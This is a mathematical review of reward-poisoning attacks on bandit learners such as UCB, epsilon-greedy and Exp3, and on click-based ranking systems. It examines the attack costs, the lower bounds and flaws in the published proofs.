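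ACE clearly did worse than the tailored attack against UCB, and even this comparison probably understates how much knowing the algorithm helps the attacker. Liu and Shroff ran the tailored attack with the margin Δ₀ = σ, which Jun and colleagues suggest when the horizon is unknown. That is fair to ACE, which doesn't use the horizon either, but with a wider margin the tailored attack would have needed far less total change to the rewards. Zuo later showed how to widen the margin without knowing the horizon.

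### A margin that shrinks to nothing

Under the oracle attack, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with fixed means, which its regret guarantee covers. ACE instead makes the arm's apparent mean rise from play to play, because it subtracts a large amount at first and less as the widths shrink. In the example, with a well-explored target, the better arm's apparent mean is on average about 0.31 below the target's on the first play, 0.14 on the tenth, 0.05 on the hundredth and 0.02 on the thousandth.

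This creates two difficulties for the proof. First, a guarantee for fixed reward distributions does not cover rewards that drift, particularly when the drift depends on past rewards. Second, the constant in a logarithmic regret bound depends on the gap, so it is unbounded if the apparent gap tends to zero.

The proof of Theorem 4, in the paper's appendix, addresses neither. It shows that the subtraction always exceeds the true gap, then concludes that the attack is effective "by the same argument" as for the constant attack. But that argument applies to a subtraction that stays the same for the whole run and strictly exceeds the gap. According to the same appendix, if the constant exactly equals the gap, the two arms tie and the attack fails, and ACE's subtraction approaches the gap over time.

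Liu and Shroff use the version of UCB whose bonus after n plays is 3σ√(log t / n). If Theorem 4 were right and UCB had played the better arm only about log t times by round t, that arm's bonus would be about 3σ, a fixed amount. But the margin by which the arm's altered average trails the target's is only about the average of the widths so far, which tends to zero as n grows. The bonus would exceed this margin, and UCB would play the arm again. So the number of plays has to grow faster than log t.

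How much faster follows from comparing the two quantities. Because early widths are larger than late ones, the average of the first n widths is close to 2β(n) when n is large. Ignoring noise, UCB returns to the arm as long as

3σ√(log t / n) > 2σ√( (2/n) × log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) ).

Both sides shrink like 1/√n, so σ and the factor 1/√n cancel, leaving

9 log t > 8 log(π²Kn²/(3δ)).

For large t, this holds until n is of order t^(9/16), ignoring slower-growing factors. With a fixed margin, the bonus eventually drops below the margin and stays there for a long time, but ACE's margin shrinks almost as fast as the bonus, so more plays do little to keep UCB away.

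The attack still succeeds, since T^(9/16) is a vanishing fraction of T, but its cost is not logarithmic. Extending the run from 100,000 rounds to ten million would multiply a logarithmic cost by 1.4 and a cost of order T^(9/16) by about 13. The simulations stopped at 100,000 rounds, where the two growth rates are hard to tell apart.

Epsilon-greedy doesn't have this problem because it has no bonus, so any lead in the averages is enough. After ten plays, the better arm's altered average is below the target's by about six times its own noise. That lead is small in absolute terms but safe, and the learner's own schedule keeps the number of plays logarithmic.

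Adding a fixed margin to ACE would restore the logarithmic rate for UCB. The oracle attack in Liu and Shroff's paper includes such a margin, but ACE does not. If the attacker subtracts an extra constant ξ each time, UCB stops returning to a non-target arm after about 9σ² log T / ξ² plays of that arm, as in the tailored attack. Choosing ξ well requires the same knowledge of UCB's bonus as choosing Δ₀ does.

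### A learner that notices the drift

A fixed margin isn't enough to justify "any bandit algorithm", because a learner that does well on fixed distributions can still respond to drifting ones in ways that hurt the attacker. An example is easy to build from the test in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*. After each play of an arm, the learner records the interval from the arm's average reward minus β(n) to the average plus β(n). If an arm's intervals ever have no point in common, the learner flags the rewards as tampered with. Without an attack, the chance that this happens at any point in the run is at most δ.

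Suppose a site runs UCB with this test and picks articles at random forever after an alarm. This is a poor way to respond, but the site still meets the assumption of Theorem 4. Without an attack, it almost always behaves exactly like UCB, so its regret is logarithmic with high probability.

Suppose this site shows the better article first and the target second. The ACE attacker has no average for the target when the first reward of about 1 arrives, so it has to leave that reward unchanged. The first interval therefore runs from about 0.69 to 1.31. On the better article's second showing, the attacker subtracts about 1 + 0.25 + 0.31 = 1.56. The learner's average drops from 1 to 0.22, and the new interval runs from −0.03 to 0.47. The two intervals do not overlap, so the alarm goes off. From then on, the site shows the target only half the time, and the attacker has to lower the reward by about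 one gap in every other round.

The oracle attack would usually pass the same test, since it shifts an arm's rewards by the same amount from the first play. Knowing the mean rewards lets the attacker produce data that a learner's guarantee covers, a benefit unrelated to the size of the subtractions.

### Later attacks that keep the target ahead

Rangi and colleagues found a simpler attack for rewards between 0 and 1. Whenever the learner plays a non-target arm, the attacker replaces the reward with 0. The attacker doesn't need to estimate anything, or even look at the rewards. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem with fixed reward distributions, in which the target keeps its true mean and every other arm has a mean of 0. The learner's regret guarantee therefore applies as stated, with a gap equal to the target's mean reward.

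For a learner whose regret is of order log T divided by the gap, they prove that the attacker changes an expected number of rewards of order

(K − 1) × log T / μ(target)².

The formula shows how the attack depends on the target's click rate, which O(log T) notation usually hides. Suppose 3% of readers click on the target article and 5% click on a rival. Over a million rounds, with the constant in front again set to 1, the learner shows the rival about 13.8 / 0.03² ≈ 15,000 times, and the attacker erases about 770 clicks. If only 1% of readers clicked on the target, the learner would show the rival nine times as often. If nobody did, all the articles would look equally bad and the attack would fail.

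Rangi and colleagues acknowledge that replacing every reward with 0 might pull rewards down "too much", and offer an alternative close to ACE in an appendix. The attacker computes an upper estimate of the gap between an arm and the target, using a slightly different confidence width, and subtracts twice that estimate from the arm's reward. An arm that used to beat the target by some amount now trails it by at least that amount, so the margin can't shrink to zero. The number of altered rewards then depends on the inverse square of the smallest gap rather than of the target's mean.

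Doubling fixes the vanishing margin but not the drift. The estimates still change as data accumulate, and the proof again applies a guarantee for fixed distributions to the result. Doubling is also a poor fit for rewards that cannot go below 0. Judging by the two formulas, it needs fewer alterations than overwriting with zeros only when the gaps exceed the target's mean. But such an arm has a mean more than twice the target's, so subtracting twice its gap makes its mean negative, which the model rules out.

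Another way to deal with the drift is to require a stronger guarantee from the learner. Ma and Zhou prove their result for no-regret learners in adversarial bandits, whose guarantee must hold even when rewards don't come from fixed distributions. Their result covers fewer algorithms than "every learner with logarithmic regret", but the guarantee doesn't assume the stability that ACE destroys.

### Must a general attack pay log T?

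Zuo's lower bound on attack cost, of order log T for epsilon-greedy, applies to every attacker, including one who knows the algorithm and every mean reward. Any attack that works on all learners with logarithmic regret must therefore cost at least that much when the learner is epsilon-greedy. The proofs don't establish that the same attack must cost as much against UCB, where an attacker who knows the algorithm needs only √(log T).

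An attack incurs cost only when the learner plays a non-target arm, so the same rule can have very different costs against different learners. For example, the oracle attack with a margin of order σ√(log T) achieves the low cost rate against UCB even if the attacker doesn't know the learner is UCB, but it costs more than necessary against epsilon-greedy.

An attacker who knows neither the arms' means nor the horizon can do something similar by letting the margin grow with the number of plays. Suppose that after an arm's nth play, the attacker pushes its average 3σn below the target's, plus the usual allowance for noise. UCB returns to the arm only while √(log t / n) exceeds n, so it plays the arm at most about (log t)^(1/3) times. The margin then contributes order σ(log T)^(2/3) to the cost, and the gaps add only (log T)^(1/3) times their sum. Epsilon-greedy makes about c log T random plays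 of each arm regardless, so the same rule has a cost of order (log T)², which is more than necessary but still far smaller than T.

In the two-armed example with 100,000 rounds and c = 1, ignoring noise, this rule has an attack cost of about 6 against UCB and 51 against epsilon-greedy, compared with about 2.4 and 12 for the tailored attacks. An attacker who knew only that the learner was one of these two could therefore keep cost growth well below log T against UCB. Not knowing which one it faced would raise the cost mainly against epsilon-greedy.

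How fast the margin grows matters in the long run. In the first version of Zuo's attack on UCB, the margin grows by a factor of 1.1 with every play. In the example, 11 or 12 random plays by epsilon-greedy would raise it only to about 0.9, and the attack would cost about 22, less than under the rule above. But over about log T random plays, this margin grows like T^0.095, which eventually exceeds any power of log T.

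These results don't prove that one attack can have a cost below log T on UCB and also succeed against every learner with logarithmic regret. The growing margin makes rewards drift just as ACE does, and a learner with an alarm could defeat it. But no lower bound in this work rules out an attack that does both. Each of Zuo's bounds covers a single algorithm and applies whether or not the attacker knows which algorithm it is, so the bounds can't show a gap in cost between informed and uninformed attackers. For unbounded rewards, exactly how much not knowing the algorithm adds to the attack cost remains an open question.

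For rewards between 0 and 1, Rangi and colleagues show that any successful attack on UCB has a cost of at least order log T, however much the attacker knows. Their own attack, which overwrites rewards with zero, achieves that order without knowledge of the algorithm, provided the target's mean reward is above 0. So on a site that learns from clicks, an attacker who finds out that the victim runs UCB can reduce the cost by at most a constant factor.

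## Adversarial bandits: attacking with only the regret rate known

Learners for adversarial bandits have a regret guarantee that holds for any sequence of rewards, even one an adversary chose. The drift that undermines the proof for ACE therefore need not be an obstacle. Ma and Zhou use this guarantee to build an attack on all such learners. Their attacker knows how fast the learner's regret grows but not which algorithm it runs.

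### Losses without a distribution

Research on adversarial bandits usually uses losses instead of rewards. Each loss is between 0 and 1. On a news site, for example, a click is a loss of 0 and no click is a loss of 1. In round t, each arm a has a loss L_t(a), and the learner sees only the loss of the arm it picks. In *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), the adversary may know the learner's algorithm but must set the round's losses before the learner randomly draws an arm.

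The arms have no fixed means, so regret compares the learner with the single arm that would have done best over the whole run:

R(T) = (sum of the losses the learner incurred) − (total loss of the best single arm).

A learner needs randomness to keep its regret small. If it runs a predictable rule such as UCB, the adversary can predict each choice and give that arm a loss of 1 and every other arm a loss of 0. After T rounds the learner has lost T. The losses of all K arms also add up to T, so the best arm has lost at most T/K, and the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K).

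### Exp3

The standard learner for this problem is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It keeps a probability for each arm, all equal at the start, and draws an arm from them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the update after each draw:

1. Divide the observed loss by the probability of the arm that produced it. The other arms get an estimate of 0.
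2. Multiply each arm's probability by exp(−η × estimate), where η is a small number called the learning rate.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The division corrects for how rarely the learner tries some arms. If an arm has probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.6, its estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6, the actual loss.

For any losses fixed in advance, Exp3's expected regret is at most

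(log K)/η + ηKT/2.

The first term is large if the learner adapts slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts to noisy estimates. The best η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and gives regret of order √(TK log K). With two arms and a million rounds, the best η is about 0.00083 and the regret bound is about 1,670.

### The template attack

The attacker begins with a template, a rule that assigns a false loss to every arm in every round. When the learner picks an arm, the attacker replaces the true loss with the template's entry for that arm. An entry can depend on the round number and the arm's true loss, which the attacker sees before replacing it, but not on the learner's earlier actions.

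As with the oracle attack, the learner's regret guarantee applies to the false losses it receives, so the attacker only has to choose a template under which playing any arm other than the target adds to the regret.

The same reasoning failed for ACE. Any attack, including ACE, can be written as a sequence of losses with one entry per arm in each round, but it matters whether that sequence depends on the learner's past choices. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives the usual terms. An oblivious adversary chooses its losses regardless of the learner's past choices, and an adaptive one lets them depend on those choices. ACE is adaptive because its subtractions depend on averages of past rewards, which depend on the arms the learner has played. A template is oblivious if the environment is, so Exp3's bound for losses fixed in advance covers it. The attacker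 doesn't need to know the losses in advance, as long as they don't depend on the learner's choices.

If the environment does react, the attacker needs a victim with a broader guarantee, such as Exp3.P. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), this variant of Exp3 has sublinear regret against both oblivious and adaptive adversaries. The broader guarantee matters in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021), where the template idea originated. The victims there are several players in a repeated game who respond to one another, so each faces an adaptive environment. In the simulations, all the players run Exp3.P.

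The stronger guarantee also excludes the learner that uses an alarm to defeat ACE. That learner is not a no-regret learner in the adversarial sense, because its regret would grow linearly under any template that set off the alarm and kept one arm clearly ahead.

### When the target's loss stays below the maximum

When the target's loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, for some fixed ρ above 0, Ma and Zhou leave that loss unchanged and set the loss of every other arm to 1. Rangi and colleagues use the same attack in terms of rewards, replacing the rewards of non-target arms with 0.

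Each time the learner misses the target, its regret relative to the target rises by at least ρ. By the same arithmetic as for the oracle attack,

expected number of misses ≤ R(T)/ρ.

Each miss adds at most 1 to the attack cost, so the cost is also at most R(T)/ρ. If the learner's regret is of order T^α, with α below 1, the number of misses and the attack cost are also of order T^α. The attacker can carry out this attack without knowing α or ρ.

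Individual clicks don't fit the assumption, because every reader who ignores the target article produces a loss of 1. But if clicks arrive at random at a steady rate, the argument works on average, with ρ equal to the target's click rate. On the site where 3% of readers click on the target and 5% on its only rival, a well-tuned Exp3 shows the rival at most 1,670/0.03 ≈ 56,000 times over a million rounds, and the attacker erases about 2,800 clicks. The estimate for a learner with logarithmic regret was 15,000 showings and 770 clicks.

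### When the target may already have the maximum loss

If the target has a loss of 1 in every round, the attacker can't make the other arms look worse than it. The attacker has to reduce the target's own loss, and the cost of a constant reduction would grow linearly with T. Ma and Zhou use one that shrinks over time:

- target's false loss in round t = the smaller of its true loss and 1 − t^(α+ε−1);
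- every other arm's false loss = 1.

The parameter ε lies between 0 and 1 − α, so the exponent α + ε − 1 is negative. Since the reduction keeps shrinking, it is never smaller than its final value, T^(α+ε−1). Each miss adds at least that much to the learner's regret, so if the regret is at most CT^α for some constant C,

misses × T^(α+ε−1) ≤ CT^α, and hence misses ≤ CT^(1−ε).

The attacker pays at most 1 for each miss. It also pays for the reductions when the learner plays the target, and these add up to at most T^(α+ε)/(α+ε). The total cost is therefore of order

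T^(1−ε) + T^(α+ε).

A larger ε makes the target look better, so the learner misses it less often, but it also increases the cost of each round in which the learner plays the target. For a learner with α = ½ and a million rounds, leaving out constant factors, the terms are as follows:

| ε | Misses, T^(1−ε) | Cost of lowering the target's loss, T^(½+ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 251,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.25 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
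| 0.4 | 4,000 | 251,000 |

The larger term determines how fast the total grows, so the best ε makes the two exponents equal. Setting 1 − ε = α + ε gives ε = (1 − α)/2 and a cost of order T^((1+α)/2), which is T^(3/4) for α = ½.

The first template has a lower attack cost if the target's loss stays far enough below 1. Ignoring constants, its cost is T^α/ρ, which is less than T^((1+α)/2) when ρ exceeds T^(−(1−α)/2). For α = ½ and a million rounds, that threshold is about 0.03, roughly the click rate of the article in the example.

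A false loss of 0.9 would look odd on a site that records only clicks. Ma and colleagues avoid such values by drawing one of the two extreme losses at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the intended loss. If nobody clicks on the target article, the attacker erases all clicks on other articles and forges a click on the target with probability t^(−1/4) when it is shown in round t. That is about one showing in ten around round 10,000 and one in 32 around round a million. In simulated games of rock-paper-scissors, with ε = 0.3 and ten million rounds, the random version had an average cost of 0.41 per round, against 0.40 for the version with fractional losses.

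### How precisely the attacker must know the regret rate

An attacker who isn't sure of α can still succeed against every learner with α below ¾ by lowering the target's loss by t^(−1/4). By the calculation above, misses are then of order T^(α+1/4) and the reductions add up to order T^(3/4), which is the best rate this method can offer only when α is ½.

An attacker who doesn't know α can use a reduction that shrinks even more slowly. If the attacker lowers the target's loss by about 1/log t, misses are at most of order T^α log T and the reductions add up to about T/log T. Both are negligible relative to T for any α below 1, but the total reduction grows almost linearly. Over a million rounds, T/log T is about 72,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, and the difference widens with time. The attack can therefore succeed without knowledge of the regret rate, but knowing it lets the attacker use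 a much smaller total reduction.

### The lower bound

Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that succeeds on every learner with regret of order T^α, where α is at least ½, has a cost of at least order T^α on some problem and learner. The learner is Exp3 with a learning rate η proportional to T^(−α). Its regret bound, (log K)/η + ηKT/2, then has terms of order T^α and T^(1−α), so the bound is of order T^α when α is at least ½.

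The proof rests on how slowly Exp3 can abandon an arm. Write p for an arm's probability and ℓ for the loss the learner has just received from it. The estimated loss is ℓ/p, so step 2 multiplies p by exp(−ηℓ/p), which is at least 1 − ηℓ/p. Losses are never negative, so step 2 can only reduce the total of all the probabilities, and the rescaling in step 3 can only raise p again. Therefore

new probability ≥ p × (1 − ηℓ/p) = p − ηℓ.

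One observed loss lowers the arm's probability p by at most η times that loss, however small p is. The probability doesn't fall in rounds when the learner plays another arm.

Now take two arms, a good one whose true loss is always 0 and a target whose loss is always 0.5. Any loss that the learner receives from the good arm must come from the attacker, so these losses add up to no more than the attack cost. The good arm starts with probability ½, which gives

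probability of the good arm ≥ ½ − η × (attack cost so far).

The attack succeeds only if this probability, averaged over the run, tends to zero. The expected cost must therefore reach about 1/(2η), which is of order T^α when η is proportional to T^(−α). Lowering the target's loss doesn't help the attacker, because the inequality holds for any non-negative target losses.

### The cost of a slow learner

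The minimum that Ma and Zhou present for attackers who don't know the victim's algorithm would also apply to an attacker who knew that the site ran Exp3, its learning rate and every future loss. Their proof, including the part in the appendix, relies only on Exp3's update rule, on losses that are never negative and on a good arm whose true loss is 0. The bound therefore measures how slowly this version of Exp3 learns, not the added difficulty of attacking without knowing the algorithm.

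In the two-armed problem, an attacker who knows nothing about the algorithm can use the first template, with ρ = 0.5, at a cost of order T^α. No attacker can achieve a lower order against this version of Exp3, so learning which algorithm the site runs would reduce the cost by at most a constant factor.

The minimum depends heavily on the learning rate. Over a million rounds, the minimum for steering Exp3 reliably is about 600 at its best learning rate, 0.00083. At a rate of T^(−3/4), or 0.00003, it is about 15,800, some 26 times as high. But the lower rate also raises the site's regret bound from 1,670 to about 22,000.

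Some learners with worst-case regret of order √T can be attacked at a lower cost than this. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) presents a learner whose regret is of order √T for any losses, but only of order log T when one arm is consistently better than the rest. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) calls this a "best-of-both-worlds" guarantee, and it holds without advance information about which kind of environment the learner faces. In the lower-bound problem, the first template gives the target a constant loss of 0.5 and the other arm a constant loss of 1. Because the target is then consistently better, Tsallis-INF plays the other arm only about log T times, and the attacker steers it to the target at a cost of order log T. The attacker uses the same template as for Exp3 and doesn't need to know which of the two it is attacking.

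### The gap between the bounds

The upper and lower bounds match when the target's loss is well below the maximum, as in the lower-bound problem, where it is 0.5. When the target's loss may be 1, the bounds leave a range from T^α to T^((1+α)/2). For α = ½ and a million rounds, this range is 1,000 to about 32,000, ignoring constants. Ma and Zhou do not determine where in this range the true minimum lies, and no later work appears to have done so.

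A neighbouring problem involves the same trade-off. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who pays the players of a repeated game to adopt a particular equilibrium. The mediator knows the game and a bound R(T) on the players' regret over T rounds, but not their algorithms. In simple games, the mediator pays a small bonus b for each round of the desired play, plus compensation when other players deviate. The bonuses add up to about bT, and the players deviate about R(T)/b times. Total payments are therefore lowest when b is about √(R(T)/T), and they are of order T^(3/4) if regret is of order √T. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough for every horizon, but they give no lower bound that matches this growth rate.

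A similar balance explains the other case, the attack on UCB with fake records in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, where Zeng and colleagues find a minimum that grows roughly as T^(2/3). Keeping the target's average a distance b above the floor for the whole run takes about bT fake records of the best possible reward, because genuine rewards keep diluting them. UCB also needs about log T/b² observations of each competing arm before that arm's bonus falls below b. The sum of bT and K log T/b² is smallest when b is about (K log T/T)^(1/3).

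The exponent is lower than ¾ because UCB mostly stops playing an arm after only log T/b² observations, whereas a regret guarantee of order √T allows √T/b plays. Over a million rounds with b = 0.03, that is about 15,000 observations compared with 33,000 plays. But the proof covers one algorithm, with random rewards and an attacker who acts only before launch, so it doesn't narrow the range that Ma and Zhou left open.

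### The attack on Exp3 in simulation

Ma and Zhou ran both templates against Exp3 (and against ExpRb, a learner designed to withstand corrupted feedback). In the easy case, the target's loss stayed below the maximum. In the hard case it didn't, and the attacker used ε = 0.25. Over a million rounds, Exp3 played the target in 98.5% of rounds in the easy case and 92.4% in the hard case. The costs for two horizons, with the growth exponents they imply, were:

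| Case | Cost, T = 100,000 | Cost, T = 1,000,000 | Implied exponent | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3,670 | 14,500 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 18,500 | 114,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

In the easy case, Exp3 missed the target about 15,000 times in a million rounds, so the attacker changed the loss by close to the maximum of 1 per miss. In the hard case, Exp3 missed about 76,000 times, so changes on those rounds could total at most about 76,000. Reductions in the target's loss could add at most the sum of t^(−1/4), about 42,000. The measured total of 114,000 was therefore close to the maximum of 118,000 for that number of misses.

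These costs are high compared with those of attacking UCB. In Zuo's simulations of the same length with a gap of 1, attacking UCB cost at most about 370, though Zuo's attacker could lower rewards without limit. Attacking Exp3 takes far more false feedback because Exp3 stops choosing an arm so gradually.

In both cases the cost grew somewhat faster than predicted. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they bound the cost only up to a constant factor, so a cost that starts low can grow faster for a while. If the predictions are right, the growth should slow at longer horizons. The simulations by Ma and colleagues run to ten million rounds and fit that pattern. In one game, three players each choose whether to volunteer for a task, and the designer wants all three to volunteer. The predicted exponent for the total cost is 0.5. From 10,000 rounds upwards, the measured exponent over each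 successive tenfold increase in rounds was about 0.65, then 0.53, then 0.52. In rock-paper-scissors, where the target is at the limit of the allowed losses and ε = 0.3 gives a predicted exponent of 0.8, the figures were 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74.

The best ε in practice also differs from the theoretical one. In rock-paper-scissors, the cost was lowest for some ε between 0.3 and 0.4, although the formula gives 0.25. Constant factors, which the formula leaves out, can account for a shift of this kind. If the cost is A × T^(1−ε) + B × T^(α+ε), the best ε is

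(1 − α)/2 + log(A/B)/(2 log T).

When misses weigh more heavily than in the formula, A exceeds B and the attacker should make the target look better than the theory implies. With A five times B and a million rounds, the best ε is about 0.31. The correction shrinks toward zero as T grows, but slowly, and is still about 0.04 with a billion rounds. To choose ε well at realistic horizons, an attacker would need to know both the rate of the learner's regret and its constants, which depend on the algorithm.

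## Ranked recommendations learned from clicks

Search engines and shops usually show a ranked list instead of a single item, and they learn from which entries people click. Computer scientists call this online learning to rank, and they call the learner a ranker. In each round the ranker picks K of its L items and puts them in order, and a user clicks on some of them or on none. (In earlier sections K was the number of arms. Here it is the length of the list.)

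Two groups published attacks on rankers in 2023, and each designed both tailored attacks and a general one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, falsify clicks throughout. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, falsify clicks in their tailored attack but change the displayed list in their general one. (Jinhang Zuo, who leads the first group, is not the Zuo whose attack on UCB uses growing margins.)

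### How people click on a list

Here, an item's click rate is the probability that a user who looks at the item clicks on it. The ranker can't observe where users look, so it relies on a click model, an assumption about how people read a list.

In the position-based model, users look at each position with a fixed probability, which is lower for positions further down the list. If half of users look at a position, an item there with a click rate of 0.6 gets a click in 30% of rounds. A user may click on several items.

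In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first appealing item and stops, so there is at most one click per round. Suppose the three items in a list have click rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the 40% of users who pass over the first item see the second, and 12% of all users click on it. Of all users, 28% see the third item and 5.6% click on it. A ranker that assumes this model treats the items above a click as seen and rejected. It gets no information about the items below, because the user never reached them.

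Zuo and colleagues' tailored attacks target PBM-UCB, a ranker for the position-based model, and CascadeUCB, one for the cascade model. Both work like UCB, but they show the K items with the highest totals instead of one. PBM-UCB also corrects for position, so showing an item in a position that half of users look at counts as half an observation. On uncorrupted data, both have regret of order log T.

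### Clicks are all or nothing

Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB calculates an amount to subtract from each reward. When the rewards are clicks, the attacker can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. If the calculated amount for a click is 0.4, the attacker must either erase the whole click, which removes more than the formula requires, or leave it, which may keep the item's estimated reward too high. The formula can also require subtracting more than 1, or subtracting in a round with no click, and then no valid change is large enough.

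Zuo and colleagues first solve this for UCB with one item per round. In effect, their attacker gives each competing item a click allowance. After n showings, the item may have kept at most

n × (target's average − 2β − Δ₀)

clicks, or none if the bracket is negative. As in the original attack, β is the confidence width of the target's average and Δ₀ is the extra margin that overcomes UCB's bonus. If a new click would exceed the allowance, the attacker erases it.

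Suppose the bracket equals 0.25 and a competitor has kept 2 clicks from 10 showings. A click on the 11th showing would make 3, which is over the allowance of 2.75, so the attacker erases it. A click on the 12th showing can stay, because the allowance is now exactly 3. Then the target happens to get few clicks, and the bracket falls to 0.2. The competitor gets no click on its 13th showing, but its 3 existing clicks now exceed the allowance of 2.6, and the attacker cannot erase past clicks.

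In this situation the attacker keeps using the last bracket it could satisfy, here 0.25. On the 14th showing a click would bring the total to 4, above the old allowance of 3.5, so the attacker erases it. On the 15th, again without a click, the 3 clicks fit the new allowance of 15 × 0.2 = 3, and the attacker switches to the lower value. Zuo and colleagues call this conservative estimation and prove that a valid change always exists. The old value is safe to use because it already allows for bad luck, and with probability at least 1 − δ the target's average never falls below the old average minus 2β.

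Under their Theorem 1, UCB then plays each competitor at most 1 + 3 log T/Δ₀² times. Because click averages can't go below 0, this bound can only hold if the target's click rate exceeds Δ₀, a condition missing from the theorem. With Δ₀ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 4,150 plays per competitor. But if the target's click rate is 0.05, UCB plays a competitor about 10,000 times even if the attacker erases all of that competitor's clicks.

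### Companions for the target

A ranker has K places to fill in every round. If the attacker suppressed every item except the target, the ranker would still have to fill the other K − 1 places with suppressed items, and the attacker would have to keep erasing their clicks forever. Zuo and colleagues therefore choose K − 1 companion items at random and protect them and the target by leaving their clicks alone. They suppress only the remaining L − K items, each to below the weakest protected item. Once the ranker shows only protected items, the attacker no longer has to erase any clicks.

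The attacker needs no information about the companions, but the attack only puts the target somewhere in the list. Zuo and colleagues assume the target has the lowest click rate of any item, so an accurate ranking of the protected set puts it last. In the cascade model, if nine companions each have a click rate of 0.2, only 13% of users reach the tenth place.

Against PBM-UCB, the attacker applies the click allowance to each unprotected item in the list. The bound on the number of times the ranker shows such an item is

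(1 + ε) log T / (2κ²Δ₀²),

where κ is the probability that users look at the last position and ε is a parameter of the ranker. If κ is 0.85, the division by κ² raises the bound by 38% compared with a list that everyone reads to the end. If κ is 0.3, it raises the bound elevenfold.

The attack on CascadeUCB has an extra step. When the attacker erases a click, CascadeUCB counts every item in the list as seen and rejected, including those below the erased click. The attacker therefore moves the click to the first protected item further down, if there is one. The feedback still has at most one click, and the protected item benefits.

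The proof for this attack contains a slip. It requires a lower bound on how often replacing a good item with a bad one loses the ranker a click, and it uses the product of the K − 1 highest click rates. In the cascade model, a user reaches the last item only by not clicking on the others, so the right quantity is a product of one minus each click rate. Wang and colleagues use that form in a similar proof. If all click rates are below one half, the slip only makes the bound looser than necessary.

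### Deleting clicks at random

The general attack of Zuo and colleagues keeps the random companions but drops the allowance, whose margin exists to overcome UCB's bonus. Whenever a user clicks on an unprotected item, the attacker deletes the click with probability

1 − (low estimate for the protected item) / (high estimate for the clicked item).

The low estimate is the item's average click rate minus its confidence width, and the high estimate is the average plus the width. The attacker calculates this for every protected item and uses the largest value. The averages come from the true clicks, before any deletion.

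Take a competitor with a click rate of 0.6 and a target with 0.3. With precise estimates, the deletion probability is 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The attacker tosses a coin for each click on the competitor, and its apparent click rate drops to 0.3. Early on, the estimates are less precise and the attacker deletes more. For 16 items and a failure probability δ of 0.1, the figures are as follows, if both items have had the same number of showings and their averages match their true click rates:

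| Showings of each item | Deletion probability | Competitor's apparent click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Although each click is all or nothing, deleting clicks at random can lower their average by any fraction. But the last row shows that this attack's margin shrinks to zero, a weakness it shares with ACE (Liu and Shroff's general attack).

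The effect on UCB is worse here than with ACE. Consider UCB with one item per round and the bonus that Zuo and colleagues assume, 1.5√(log t / n) after n plays. The allowance for error in the competitor's own click rate pushes its average down, but the deletion formula scales this allowance by the ratio of the two click rates, here one half. Over many plays, the push comes to about √(log t / n), which is less than the bonus. Only the target's own bonus and the allowance for error in its click rate hold the competitor back. If x is the competitor's share of the rounds, and noise is ignored, the two totals balance when

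0.5/√x = 3.5/√(1 − x),

which gives x = 1/50. UCB keeps playing the competitor in about 2% of rounds however long the run lasts, and each of those plays costs the attacker 0.3 of a deletion on average. The cost grows linearly, so the attack fails by the usual definition. The same calculation predicts failure whenever the target's click rate is less than three quarters of the competitor's.

A fixed margin would prevent this. For example, the attacker could aim for 90% of the target's click rate, so that the competitor's apparent rate settles at 0.27.

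According to Theorem 4, the attack nevertheless works on any ranker that rarely chooses suboptimal items. In the first version of the paper, "rarely" means on the order of log T times. In the published version, Zuo and colleagues allow any number R(T) that grows more slowly than T, and note that PBM-UCB and CascadeUCB meet this condition with R(T) of order log T. Both rankers meet it on honest data, but, as with ACE, the proof doesn't show that they still do when the gaps close.

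### What generality costs with clicks

Zuo and colleagues summarise their results in a table, given here without constant factors. "Gap" means how far an item's click rate exceeds the target's. The sums run over the competing items, and p* is the product of click rates from the proof for CascadeUCB.

| Ranker | Rounds without the target, divided by log T | Cost divided by log T, for large T |
|---|---|---|
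| UCB, one item per round | (L − 1)/Δ₀² | sum of (gap + Δ₀)/Δ₀² |
| PBM-UCB | (L − K)(1 + ε)/(κ²Δ₀²) | sum of (1 + ε)(gap + Δ₀)/(κ²Δ₀²) |
| CascadeUCB | (L − K)/(p*Δ₀²) | sum of (gap + Δ₀)/Δ₀² |
| Any ranker | not specified | sum of (gap + 4β(1)) |

They conclude that the general attack costs more because its bound contains β(1), the large confidence width after a single showing, but the formulas don't support this. With a gap of 0.3, a margin Δ₀ of 0.1, 16 items and δ = 0.1, the tailored attack on UCB has a coefficient of (0.3 + 0.1)/0.01 = 40 per competitor. For the general attack, β(1) is 1.77 and the coefficient is 7.4, so the table, read literally, gives the general attack less than a fifth of the tailored attack's cost.

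The two coefficients measure different things. The tailored one includes the number of times UCB returns to a competitor, which is why it is divided by Δ₀², where the attacker chooses Δ₀. The general one measures altered clicks per showing, and the log T factor (R(T) in the published version) accounts for the number of showings. The general coefficient is also far too high, because an attacker can delete at most one click per showing of an item.

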